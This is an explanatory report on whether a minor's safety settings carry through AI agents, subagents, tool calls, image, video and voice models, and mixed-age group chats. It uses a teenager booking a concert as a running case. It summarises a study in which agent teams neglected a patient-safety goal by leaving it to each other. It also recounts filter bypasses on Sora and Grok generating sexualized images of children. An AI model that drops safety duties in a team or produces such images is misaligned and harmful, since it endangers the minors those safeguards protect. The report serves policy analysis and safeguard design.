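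The agent then writes a summary. The ordinary chat protections are most likely to work at this step, because the summary appears in the girl's own conversation, where a classifier can read it. But if the venue's page lists "18+, ID required" and the summary gives only the band, price and start time, nothing in the text will show that the plan is unsuitable for her. A coded check on minimum ages would catch the problem only if the agent kept the age limit when it condensed the page.

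To get the ticket, the agent may have to create an account, tick a box confirming that the buyer is an adult, accept the terms and pay. It can do all of this without writing anything a content filter would block. Atlas's agent paused on some sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user was watching. That is a reasonable guard against an agent's mistakes, but it would not enforce her policy, because the user watching is the 14-year-old who asked for the ticket.

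### What parents can switch off

When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, the teen settings were fairly complete for a new product. A parent's existing choices carried over to ChatGPT conversations in the browser, and the parent could turn off agent mode and browser memories, which stored details from the sites a user visited. OpenAI offered agent mode only on paid plans, so a teenager with a free account could not use it even if a parent left it on.

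Less than a year later, OpenAI moved Atlas's browsing functions to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* covers what will happen to users' bookmarks, open tabs, history, cookies and chats, but not to Safe Search or the parental settings. In late November 2026, OpenAI's chart of teen protections still listed Safe Search under Atlas, which had been due to stop working on 9 August. The filter may well have moved with the browsing functions, but a parent could not tell from either document. The replacement also seems more capable, since it supports downloads and logging in to accounts, whereas Atlas's agent could not download files at launch.

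In December, OpenAI's help page still listed the parental switches for ChatGPT Work's cloud browser and for network access by its code as on by default, as they were in September 2026. OpenAI does not say there whether either switch affects the Chrome extension or the desktop app's browser. A mother who turns both switches off closes two routes to the checkout, but others, such as plugins, may still be open.

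Some duties also apply only in Chat. OpenAI is gradually introducing notices that tell a linked parent when ChatGPT has ended a conversation, or temporarily suspended the account, over a serious concern about violence. Conversations in ChatGPT Work, Codex or voice mode can't trigger either action. Quiet Hours do cover ChatGPT Work. The difference makes sense, because blocking an account for the evening takes one stored setting, while an alert needs software that can recognise a worrying message in each product or mode.

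OpenAI says its other safety protections still apply when a parent leaves a feature on. That may be true of agents, but outsiders have little to check it against, because the areas OpenAI listed for its under-18 evaluations do not include browsing or delegation.

Google's main distinction is between reading pages and acting for the user. Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome* describes an assistant that answers questions using the page in the current tab. Parents who supervise a child of 13 or over can turn it off through Family Link, Google's parental-control service. Auto browse, a separate feature, carries out tasks such as filling a shopping cart, reserving a restaurant table or scheduling an appointment, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Google restricts auto browse to users aged 18 or over, according to *Chrome auto-browse*, a guide by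 the software company eesel AI.

Under Google's rules, a 14-year-old might be able to ask about a venue's page but could not send an agent to book. With ChatGPT Work, she can send an agent to public websites unless a parent objects. Google's restriction avoids most of the trouble at the checkout, as long as Google has the right age for the account, but it also prevents a 17-year-old from using an agent for routine tasks like booking a haircut.

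### What a subagent is told

The girl's agent may pass parts of the job to subagents, and a subagent usually starts with only the brief it receives. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), each agent had its own conversation and exchanged information with the others only through messages, task assignments and shared files. If the first agent in such a system leaves a rule out of the brief, the subagent won't know it, however well the company trained its model.

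A brief could include her policy in several forms. "The user is 14" leaves the subagent to infer the restrictions from its training, but it reveals a child's age to every program in the chain. "All-ages events only, no purchases" reveals less and is easier to enforce, but it won't help the subagent decide whether to recommend a late train home. The brief could instead contain a reference for looking up the policy on her account. This keeps the policy up to date and hides her age, but it works only for agents with permission to look it up.

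Whichever form the company chooses, the harness should add it to every brief automatically. Otherwise the rule depends on a model recognizing, each time, that the user's age is relevant to a search for venues.

Summaries can also omit or change the policy. On a long task, an agent may replace its earlier messages with notes such as "three venues found, prefers standing, budget £40". Suppose the original instruction is "don't buy anything without asking her mum", and the first summary shortens this to "confirm before buying". The ticket agent then gets a yes from the girl without asking her mum. The harness can avoid both problems by supplying the policy again, word for word, after each summary.

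Stored memory causes the opposite problem, because information can outlast the rule that was supposed to control it. OpenAI's Health feature is a documented example. If a parent turns it off, ChatGPT disconnects the data source and deletes the synced health data but keeps existing chats. If the girl had discussed her weight records in one of those chats, any agent that could read it could still find the figures.

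An age kept only as a memory would also be unreliable, since it would disappear if someone turned memory off, and there are good reasons to do so. Josh Golin of Fairplay told Engadget that a chatbot that remembers less about a user is less likely to form a relationship with them, and Engadget's writer advised parents to consider disabling saved memories. In ChatGPT, the girl should keep her teen protections even with memory off, because OpenAI ties them to the account.

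### Tools with nowhere to put an age

At some point the agent will probably use a tool that another company runs. Many assistants connect to such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for the messages between them. MCP has a place for extra information about each request, and Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists the labels that the July 2026 version reserves there. They cover things like the protocol version, the name and capabilities of the assistant's software, and data for tracing faults, but none is for the user's age or policy.

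A company can add its own labels, so OpenAI could define one for a teenager's age bracket. MCP would help because it requires each request to contain everything needed to process it, so the assistant would have to send the bracket every time. But the label would have no effect unless the tool's developer had written code to act on it.

According to OpenAI's *Reference* for developers, ChatGPT currently sends outside tools the user's language, a rough location, a hint about their device, and anonymised codes for the user, the conversation and the organisation. The list does not include the user's age or a marker for teen accounts.

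| Standard or product | What it can carry | Age or user policy |
|---|---|---|
| MCP request information | Protocol version, details of the assistant's software, tracing data | No reserved label, but companies can add one |
| MCP authorization | A pass for one tool, with a list of permissions | Permissions, which could leave out purchases |
| ChatGPT's calls to outside tools | Language, rough location, device hint, anonymised codes | None listed |
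| OpenID Connect sign-in | Name, picture, birth date and similar details | Optional birth date, but no policy among the profile details |

MCP's authorization system is more promising because it can limit what a tool does without disclosing why. In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the assistant gets an access token, a digital pass that lists permissions called scopes, such as "files:read". A company could give the girl's assistant a token that lets it look up tickets but not buy them. The ticket tool would then refuse a purchase without receiving her age.

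Three features of the standard make this less secure for her than it sounds:

- Authorization is optional, so some tools will not use it.
- When a token lacks a permission, the standard recommends that an assistant acting for a user request a wider one. If the girl is the person who approves the request, the limit holds only when the service that issues tokens refuses her.
- A token works for one tool, which may not pass it on. This is sensible security, but if the ticket tool calls a payment company, somebody has to set up the restriction again.

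The OpenID Foundation lists birth date among the profile details a service can request through OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for signing in to one service with an account from another. The field is optional, and documentation from Ory, a company that makes sign-in software, shows that the year can be entered as 0000, meaning omitted. Without the year, a service can't distinguish a 14-year-old from a 40-year-old. Even with a full birth date, the ticket seller would not know that the girl's mother had turned purchases off.

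OpenAI avoids some of this by holding every tool in its directory to one standard. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* require plugins, its name for these tools, to suit general audiences, including users aged 13 to 17. They also ban the sale of goods such as vapes, weapons and prescription drugs to anyone. Because these rules cover everyone, a tool can apply them without her age. The standard also restricts adults, since OpenAI will not support plugins for over-18s until it has suitable age verification and controls.

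A single standard cannot reflect one parent's choices, and some developers want a higher age limit than OpenAI's. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Age limitation in ChatGPT App submission*, EdgarM explained that company policy did not allow them to offer a beauty service to minors, even though the content was suitable from 13. Mark G., replying for OpenAI's team, said that ChatGPT did not yet have built-in age controls and that a consent screen would be a practical solution, although it would not verify anything. So even if OpenAI had placed the girl's account in ChatGPT for Teens, the beauty app would still have to ask her whether she was 18.

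The plugin rules also require tools to collect as little data as possible. A tool may not request the full conversation or gather broad profile data "just in case". This protects the girl's privacy, but it also means a tool won't learn her age from the chat. Sending a narrow permission, such as "no purchases", would fit these rules better than sending her birth date.

Purchases happen outside OpenAI's control. Plugins may sell only physical goods, so she might find a band T-shirt through one but probably not an electronic ticket. She usually has to pay on the seller's own website. An agent with a browser can also visit a shop that has no plugin, where the directory's bans do not apply.

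*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), a draft standard from February 2026, proposes a check before each tool call. Software would describe who is asking, what action they want, what it affects and in what context, then send that description to a separate policy service. The tool would run only if the service approved the call. For the girl, the service could look up her policy and refuse the payment regardless of what the brief had left out. This is close to the check at the moment of action that the inheritance rule needs, but companies would have to adopt the standard and include the girl, not just her assistant, in the description of who is asking.

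### Five hand-overs

Suppose, with invented figures, that the girl's request goes through five hand-overs, and that each keeps her rule 98 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that the rule survives all five is:

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

So the rule is lost by the end of almost one request in ten. To keep it in 99 per cent of requests over five hand-overs, each hand-over would have to pass the rule on about 99.8 per cent of the time.

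The result depends on how each agent gets the rule. In the middle column below, each agent copies the rule from the one before, so if one agent loses it, all later agents lack it too. In the last column, software looks up the rule on her account at every step, and each lookup works 98 per cent of the time.

| Hand-over | Rule present if copied | Rule present if looked up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistant to planner | 98.0% | 98.0% |
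| 2. Planner to its own summary | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| 3. Summary to venue finder | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| 4. Venue finder to ticket agent | 92.2% | 98.0% |
| 5. Ticket agent to seller's tool | 90.4% | 98.0% |

Looking the rule up cuts the chance of an unprotected purchase at the last step from 9.6 to 2 per cent, because earlier mistakes no longer affect that step. But across the whole journey, there is still about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of the five lookups fails, so an earlier agent could still show her something unsuitable.

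In practice, some hand-overs will be less reliable than others. The one to the seller's tool is likely to be the worst, since the tool may have no field for the rule. If that last hand-over kept the rule half the time and the other four kept it 98 per cent of the time, the rule would survive the whole chain only 46 per cent of the time. A company that improved its summaries from 98 to 99 per cent would barely change that figure.

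Failures may cluster in one part of the system. If engineers forget to attach the policy to one type of subagent, every request that uses that subagent loses the rule. The rule could hold in 98 per cent of requests overall and still fail every time in one feature, so a company needs a separate figure for each route a request can take.

### Agents that leave safety to each other

The problems discussed so far involve rules that don't reach the agent. Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams of agents that had been given a safety goal but still did worse on it than one agent working alone.

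In the main experiment, a model had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose a balance. Sometimes one agent did all the work. In the team version, a project manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

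With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. But stronger models did not reliably have wider gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

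Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for these behaviours. This is good evidence for the explanation, though it relies on a model's reading of the transcripts, and the link was much weaker in the news task.

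Having agents review each other's work did not consistently help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not reliably. The next table shows how much each of three other changes raised the sepsis score above the ordinary team's, averaged across the models.

| Change to the team | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught |
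|---|---|
| Manager writes a safety specification and shares it with everyone | 15 points |
| One agent becomes safety lead, with authority to change any part | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |

The specification alone helped modestly and inconsistently. It did not make agents test more or find more problems, and the researchers infer that it made each agent's decisions more cautious. The safety lead changed who checked the finished program. Using both the specification and the safety lead was most reliable in the two programming tasks, and it also worked best when teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients.

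For the concert trip, the specification could be a short page that the harness gives to every agent: choose only all-ages events, buy nothing, make no declarations about her age, and pass any sign of distress back to the main assistant. A safety lead agent would receive the finished plan and her age, and could change any part of the plan. It might notice that a suitable gig ends 40 minutes after the last train, which neither the agent that found the venue nor the one that looked up trains would have had reason to check.

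The experiment is only indirect evidence about teenagers. It used no policies for minors, and neither did the tests of SEAgent, ActGov and Harness-MU. All the models were Claude models. The sepsis teams were also balancing two goals, whereas a "no purchases" rule involves no trade-off and ordinary software can enforce it. The findings seem most relevant to duties and to limits that need judgement. For example, an agent that reads something alarming in the girl's booking notes may treat it as outside its job, even with her whole policy in its context and permission to raise an alert.

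## Does the rule survive in images, video and voice?

The girl planning her concert trip also wants a poster of herself and a friend in stage clothes. The model she chats with passes her request to a separate image model, so her policy has to stay in force through another hand-over. The company also has to turn a rule about words into one about pictures.

### From the request to the finished poster

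A teenager's request for an image may change before it reaches the image model, because another model often expands a few words into a longer description. The company can check the request, the rewritten prompt and the result, but each check needs information about her to apply a rule for teens.

| What the filter checks | What it might catch | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Her request and any photo she uploads | "Make us look much thinner" | Her policy, and whether the photo shows a minor |
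| The rewritten prompt | Unsuitable details that the rewriting added | Her policy, sent separately because the prompt may not mention her age |
| The finished image, or a video's frames and sound | A bad result from an innocent prompt | Her policy, to decide how strict to be |

The ban on sexual images of children applies to everyone, so it doesn't depend on information from her account. Rewriting prompts can help, and OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) lists it among the company's defences against suggestive video. But rewriting could also turn "me and my friend on stage" into "two glamorous young women on stage", and a filter that received only the new prompt would have no sign that both are 14.

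One filter is not enough even for the general rules. For the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and counted how many of the bad results each filter would have caught. In thinking mode, the model reasons about the request before it generates the image.

| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images that broke OpenAI's policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
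| Of those, caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of those, caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of those, caught by at least one filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| All generated images that were bad and got past both | 0.9% | 0.8% |

OpenAI trained the thinking mode to turn harmful requests into harmless pictures. It produced far fewer harmful images than the other mode, but the filters missed a larger share of them. Overall, the two modes were about equally safe, so training and filtering seem able to partly make up for each other.

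The newer *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that unsafe images would have reached the user for 1.09 per cent of such prompts with one version of the model and 1.41 per cent with the other. The figure for Images 2.0 on the same test was 1.64 per cent, but the differences could be due to chance.

Neither image card gives a score for teen accounts or describes stricter filtering for them. The newer card's categories include sexual content, violence and self-harm, but not body image, so a poster of dangerously thin girls might well count as a safe result. The teen rules may still work in the chat model that first receives her request, but these figures don't measure that.

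Video gives the filters more to check. In 2024, Sora's output filters scanned two frames a second. If those frames were evenly spaced, the filters would have a 60 per cent chance of missing a picture shown for a fifth of a second. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports further checks on written descriptions of scenes and on transcripts of the sound. A transcript may leave out a scream or a mocking tone.

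In OpenAI's tests, Sora 2's filters blocked 95.1 per cent of unsafe videos in the violence and gore category, the lowest rate, and 99.7 per cent in the self-harm category, the highest. The self-harm filter also blocked 5.4 per cent of harmless videos, more than any other filter. OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to users it thought might be under 18. This should raise both rates on teen accounts, but OpenAI did not split the results by age.

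### Maker, viewer and person depicted

A policy stored on a minor's account protects her well only when she makes a picture, not when she looks at one or appears in one.

| The girl's role | Example | Does her account's policy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | She asks for the poster | Yes, if it reaches the filters |
| Viewer | She scrolls past a stranger's video | Only in apps that check her account |
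| Person depicted | An adult uploads a photo of her and asks for changes | No, because the software looks up the adult's policy |

In the third case, the inheritance rule can work correctly and still leave her unprotected. The user u in A(u) is the adult, and a better age check would only confirm that he gets the adult version. To protect her, the company needs either a rule about pictures of minors that applies to every user, or a way to attach her own policy to her face. The same problem could arise if an assistant in a group chat made pictures from members' profile photos.

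A rule about pictures of minors requires software that can recognise minors. For the first Sora, OpenAI built a classifier to judge whether an image showed a real person under 18. In tests on almost 5,000 images, it missed 34 of 1,589 realistic children, about 2 per cent, and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic adults. It did much worse on cartoons and other fictional children, flagging 323 of 1,050 images that OpenAI meant to allow. OpenAI also acknowledged that models of this kind may underestimate the ages of people from some racial groups. The results include no separate figure for people close to 18, who are probably the hardest to judge.

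OpenAI relaxed its response to uploads that seemed to show a minor. In December 2024, when Sora was open only to adults, it refused to turn any photo containing a minor into a video. Sora 2, launched in September 2025, instead applied tighter filters to material based on an upload that seemed to show a minor. In March 2026, OpenAI announced in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) that users could make videos from photos of family and friends. Users had to confirm that everyone shown had agreed, and photos of children faced the strictest filters. A classmate could confirm this without asking the girl, so her protection still depended mainly on the filters.

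### Sora and lending a face

Sora's "cameo" feature, later renamed "characters", came closer to attaching a policy to a person's likeness. Users recorded their face and voice, chose who could put them in videos, and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that featured them, including other people's drafts. Sora placed extra limits on how others could use a teenager's likeness. If the girl had let her adult cousin use her likeness, some of her rules would have applied to videos made on his account, because Sora linked the likeness to her.

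The design depended on the video staying in the app. Common Sense Media's October 2025 assessment, which rated Sora an "Unacceptable Risk" for teenagers, found that users could easily get around the measures against downloading other people's cameos. A friend could then post a humiliating video elsewhere, where withdrawing permission would have no effect. Parents could control only direct messages, continuous scrolling and whether the feed was personalized, and they could not find out who had permission to use their child's face.

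Common Sense Media also found that Sora made cheerful videos about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, with no crisis resources. Such a video breaks a limit on content and also fails a duty to point the user to help. A chat reply can end with a helpline number, but a ten-second clip has no obvious place for one unless the app shows it alongside.

Good Morning America's *What parents need to know about Sora* (2025) reports that when ABC News asked OpenAI about Sora's safety, the company pointed to its website, which described Sora as "built with safety from the start". The safeguards it cited included consent for cameos, watermarks and limits on mature content for teenagers. Common Sense Media complained that some of these safeguards were easy to bypass.

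Two weeks later, the campaign group Ekō reported a test of both making and viewing videos. Its researchers used teen accounts to make 22 harmful videos, including school-shooting roleplays and a young girl taking drugs. Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) also describes a feed that recommended violent and antisemitic videos within minutes of sign-up. The group's announcement doesn't give the number of attempts, so the test shows that the filters could fail on teen accounts but not how often. Some of the 22 videos suggested self-harm, which makes the 99.7 per cent score for self-harm less reassuring.

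When Sora launched, OpenAI used classifiers to try to keep everything in the public feed within its under-18 policies, whoever was watching. This amounts to a strictest-member rule for a whole audience. OpenAI's *Sora feed philosophy* listed unhealthy dieting and comparisons of people's appearance among the content it filtered out, so the feed had the kind of body-image rule that the image cards do not measure. By March 2026, OpenAI was describing a feed suitable for all users, with further filtering for teen accounts. This is closer to a per-recipient rule, and it makes a viewer's protection depend more on whether the app has her correct age.

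Sora's app and website closed on 26 April 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the date developers would lose access. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported in March that the company also said it would not support video generation in ChatGPT. In late November, OpenAI's chart of teen protections still had a row for Sora but none for image generation or voice, both of which teenagers can use.

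### What Grok did to children in other people's photos

People depicted in images faced this problem on a large scale with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to alter photos of real people, and it produced sexualized images of adults and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images between 29 December and 8 January, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. About 23,000 of them were of children, which is less than 1 per cent of the total but averages about 2,100 a day.

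Even children without accounts could be affected, because a stranger could take an ordinary photo from someone's post, alter it and circulate the result on the same network (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

Grok also failed to protect teenagers who used it. Common Sense Media (2026) tested it in January with accounts representing teenagers and found that it did not reliably identify them as teenagers. Even in Kids Mode, it produced sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas. Robbie Torney, who led the nonprofit's AI assessments, criticized the company for putting the image feature behind a paywall instead of removing it. A paywall reduces the number of people who can make such images, but it does not protect children in photos from users who pay.

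X seems to have thought about child safety mostly in terms of who has an account. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, examined the risk reports that EU law requires X to publish. They treated protecting minors mainly as a matter of age checks and access to the platform, and none of the three annual reports assessed Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A company that considers only whether its users are children will miss children who appear in material that adults upload.

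*Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026) concluded in June that Grok's image tool had launched without proper safeguards and that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law. The companies argued that users were responsible because they had written the prompts. The commissioner rejected this because the companies provided the service, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). The companies added safeguards during the investigation and promised quarterly reports and independent audits, but the commissioner cannot order changes.

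Other cases were still open in early December 2026:

- The European Commission has been investigating since January whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok.
- The UK regulator Ofcom opened a case on 12 January that covered both illegal content and the protection of child users. On 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content and to complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert.
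- Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about their safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak ones was itself unlawful.

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect the same week Vergnolle's article appeared. A ban fits this harm better than a teen setting does because it doesn't depend on the user's age.

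### Voice

A company can hold back an image until the filters have finished, but speech reaches the listener as the model produces it. Suppose a voice model speaks 150 words a minute and a safety check takes two seconds. Without a delay, the user hears five more words before the check can stop the sentence. Delaying every reply by two seconds would prevent that, but it would make conversation awkward.

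ChatGPT's current voice models, GPT-Live-1 and a smaller version for free users, can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes live checks on both sides of the conversation. If they detect a possible problem, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. She may miss the text if she is talking with the phone in her pocket. An adult may not find out that a call was ended, because OpenAI's notices to parents about conversations it ends over violence do not cover voice.

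OpenAI tested the models on difficult prompts from real voice conversations, choosing ones that the previous models had handled imperfectly. A score of 1 would mean that every reply was safe.

| Category | GPT-Live-1 | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Self-harm | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Both models did worst on emotional reliance, which the teen rules restrict and which a warm voice could encourage. GPT-Live-1 scored slightly lower there than the model it replaced (0.88), though the difference could be chance. It did better, at 0.91, on prompts that OpenAI invented. OpenAI thinks real conversations may be harder because they are longer and more ambiguous, and because some users keep pushing for an unsafe answer.

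The card has no results for teen accounts. OpenAI's testers examined "child-coded voice", but the card gives no scores and does not define the term, which could mean a user who sounds like a child or a model that does. Outside evidence is also missing, because the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 audit left out voice.

GPT-Live also passes harder questions to OpenAI's other models and, according to the card, relies on those models' own safety training. They need the girl's policy just as they do when she types.

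### After the file leaves the app

Once someone downloads a picture or recording, the app's filters no longer control who sees or hears it. A 12-year-old with no AI account can watch a reposted video on TikTok or in a family group chat. Deleting the original won't remove those copies.

Some information can travel with a file. OpenAI adds C2PA metadata, a standard record of where a file came from, and an invisible watermark called SynthID to its images. A screenshot may remove the metadata, which is one reason to add a watermark to the image itself. Since 31 July 2026, OpenAI has also added SynthID to supported ChatGPT voice recordings, and its public checking tool can detect these signals in supported audio files, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

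These labels record origin, and OpenAI doesn't mention an age rating in its descriptions of them. Another app could use the labels to identify a video as coming from an AI model, but it would have to run its own classifier to check whether the video suits a 14-year-old.

An age rating in the label could help viewers if apps agreed on the categories and acted on them. The rating should describe the content, not the safety rules set for the person who made it, because including a minor's rules would reveal to every recipient that a minor had made the file. Origin labels can also expose a teenager, since the visible watermark on many Sora videos included the creator's name. No rating would help the person depicted, who may be humiliated because adults are watching.

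For the worst material, services can check the file itself. OpenAI compared every image and video uploaded to the first Sora with known child sexual abuse material, using software from the nonprofit Thorn, and reported confirmed matches to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A second Thorn tool looked for uncatalogued material. Neither tool relies on the age of the uploader or of the account that made the file, but both would let through a fake video of the girl drunk at a concert.

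## Whose rule governs a group chat with adults and minors?

At the end of her concert planning, the 14-year-old is in a group chat with two adult cousins and a friend, and an assistant answers all four. One cousin asks where to get a drink after the show. The inheritance rule doesn't determine what the assistant should write, because A(u) describes one user's policy and four people will read the reply.

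| Answer | What happens to the cousin's question | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest-member rule | The assistant declines, or suggests a place that admits under-18s | Adults lose answers their own policies allow |
| Per-recipient rule | The cousins see a list of bars and the girl sees something else | People in one chat no longer read the same conversation |
| Separate rooms by age | The cousins ask in a chat that the girl cannot enter | The family cannot plan together |
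| Rule set by the host | It depends on what the person who started the chat chose | The host may be careless, or may be the person she needs protection from |

### How ChatGPT's group chats worked

OpenAI launched group chats in November 2025 in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and began expanding them worldwide a week later. Up to 20 people could join through a link that any member could share. If someone under 18 used the chat, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone in it, which is close to a strictest-member rule. Parents could also turn group chats off.

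ChatGPT also chose a model according to the subscription plan of the person it was answering, and counted the reply towards that person's usage limit. If a cousin with a paid plan asked about trains, his plan determined the model, while the girl's age determined how cautious the reply should be. If she asked the next question, ChatGPT applied her plan and usage limit.

Each rule makes sense on its own, since usage belongs to one person but everyone reads the reply. Together, though, they could make the girl's protection depend on whose question ChatGPT is answering, because two models may not apply the same caution equally well.

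The group rule was also narrower than a full strictest-member rule. OpenAI promised to reduce sensitive content, but did not explain whether the rest of a teenager's policy applied in the group. If the girl's mother had switched off image generation, the cousin might still have been able to request a picture in the group, and the girl would have seen it.

In July 2026, OpenAI stopped users from creating new group chats and closed existing ones to new members. Existing groups are now read-only in the UK, but members elsewhere can keep writing as long as messaging stays enabled.

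Nobody appears to have published a test of this rule, or of any AI assistant in a group of adults and minors. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants whose work affects more than one person. Of the 118 risks it catalogues, six arose in households or families and two in education, and it describes no test of a mixed-age group. Studies of young users usually involve one user and one model. Examples are *SaplingGuard* (2026), a set of safety checks for teenagers' chats, and the simulated conversations by Arif and colleagues.

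The most closely related findings are discouraging. In one study that Chen and colleagues reviewed, models leaked more private information in group conversations than in comparable one-to-one chats. In others, assistants misidentified who was speaking or being addressed. A policy tied to one person will not work if the assistant confuses that person with someone else in the chat.

### When a friend summons the assistant

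Snapchat and Meta put an assistant inside a messaging app, so other people may also read its reply to a user. Fox News reported when the feature was new that Snapchat users can mention the My AI chatbot in a conversation with friends and ask it a question "on behalf of the group". Datatechvibe's *Snap Expands In-app Parental Tools on Family Center* reports that parents can stop My AI from responding to their teenager's chats.

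On that wording, the block depends on who asks. If the girl's mother has turned off My AI for her but the friend mentions it in their shared chat, the girl may still be able to read its answer. Snap does not seem to have published a rule for this case.

Meta doesn't seem to have a rule for chats with adults and minors either. Common Sense Media pointed out that Meta's assistant appears alongside real friends in teenagers' message lists. According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, the company trained the assistant to respond safely to teenagers. It is unclear from this how the assistant responds when an adult asks the question and a teenager is reading. An assistant that anyone in a chat can summon needs to check the policies of its readers as well as the policy of the person who summoned it.

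### Applying everyone's limits at once

For a group G with members u₁ to uₙ, the strictest-member rule is:

A(G) = A(u₁) ∩ A(u₂) ∩ … ∩ A(uₙ)

One option is to let the assistant do something only if every member's own policy allows it. This rule is attractive mainly because it is simple, since everyone reads the same reply and software has to check it only once. It may be the only workable rule for a voice assistant that everyone in a room hears through one loudspeaker.

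Either cousin can still ask about bars in a private chat, so the rule restricts them less than it appears to. That makes it a reasonable choice for a family planning a trip.

Its name is slightly misleading because a group may have no single strictest member. Suppose the girl may make images but not purchases, while her friend may make purchases but not images. Together they can do neither, although neither girl's policy forbids both. If one cousin has turned on the sensitive-content setting for himself, the group also loses whatever that setting blocks. Adding a member can remove actions from A(G) but never add any.

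Roblox, an online gaming platform with many young players, has a text filter for a similar purpose. Developers use it for text that every player can see, such as a message on a sign. In older threads on Roblox's developer forum, developers complained that it blocked too much. One wrote in *Filter System Help* that it "tags nearly everything", and another wrote in *Question about Chat:FilterStringAsync* that it rejected many perfectly normal guild names. These are anecdotes, but a filter that has to suit every possible reader is likely to be too restrictive.

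### Giving each reader a different version

Some platforms already filter by recipient. When someone posts an image in a shared Discord channel and the software flags it as sexual or graphic, teenagers see a blurred version while adults see the original by default. Teenagers cannot turn this filter off, but it covers only images, not text messages, voice or calls. Meta announced a similar filter for suspected nude images in teenagers' direct messages, and under-16s cannot disable it, according to Good Morning America.

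Roblox can filter text for a specific reader. Its developer reference page, *TextFilterResult*, describes a method that adjusts text such as a pet's name to the recipient's "age and other details". The equivalent method for chat now returns an empty string because Roblox has moved chat filtering to a separate service.

All these filters work on what people post, whereas an assistant would have to write more than one answer to the same question. For example, it might suggest three bars to the cousins and three late-opening cafés to the girl. If a cousin then wrote "let's meet at the second one", the girl would go to the wrong place. Hiding the reply from her, with a note that it is unavailable, would avoid the mix-up, but the cousin might still type the bar's name in his next message.

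The assistant would also need separate chat histories for the girl and her cousins. If she later asks "what did we decide?", a model with the cousins' version in its context could easily tell her about the bar. To answer her, the harness would have to give the model only the messages she was allowed to see.

That could take a lot of processing. In *Which String Filter to Use*, another older forum thread, a Roblox developer expected to hit rate limits by filtering a public chat separately for every reader. The developer in *Filter System Help* wanted to store one result for under-13s and another for everyone else. An assistant could similarly write one reply per policy, so ten adults with one policy and two teenagers with another would need two replies instead of twelve. It would have to write more replies as parents choose different settings.

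### Keeping adults and minors in separate rooms

Separating adults and children works best when they don't know each other. If a stranger can't message a child at all, there are no messages from him to filter.

Roblox takes this approach to chat between players. In January, Roblox (2026) announced that it was requiring an age check for chat worldwide, plus parental consent for children under 9. It sorts users into six age groups and lets them chat with their own group and similar ones. Tubefilter's *After a string of child safety lawsuits, Roblox is age-checking everyone* (2025) found the company's examples confusing. In one, a 12-year-old can chat with anyone up to 15, and in another, an 18-year-old can chat with 16-year-olds and, through a "Trusted Connection", with a sibling as young as 13.

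These permissions apply to pairs of people, so they don't separate players into closed groups. If the same pattern holds at other ages, a 15-year-old could chat with both a 12-year-old and a 17-year-old who are not allowed to chat with each other. An assistant that all three could use might then pass messages between those two. For example, if the 12-year-old asked it to summarise the plan, it could repeat what the 17-year-old had written.

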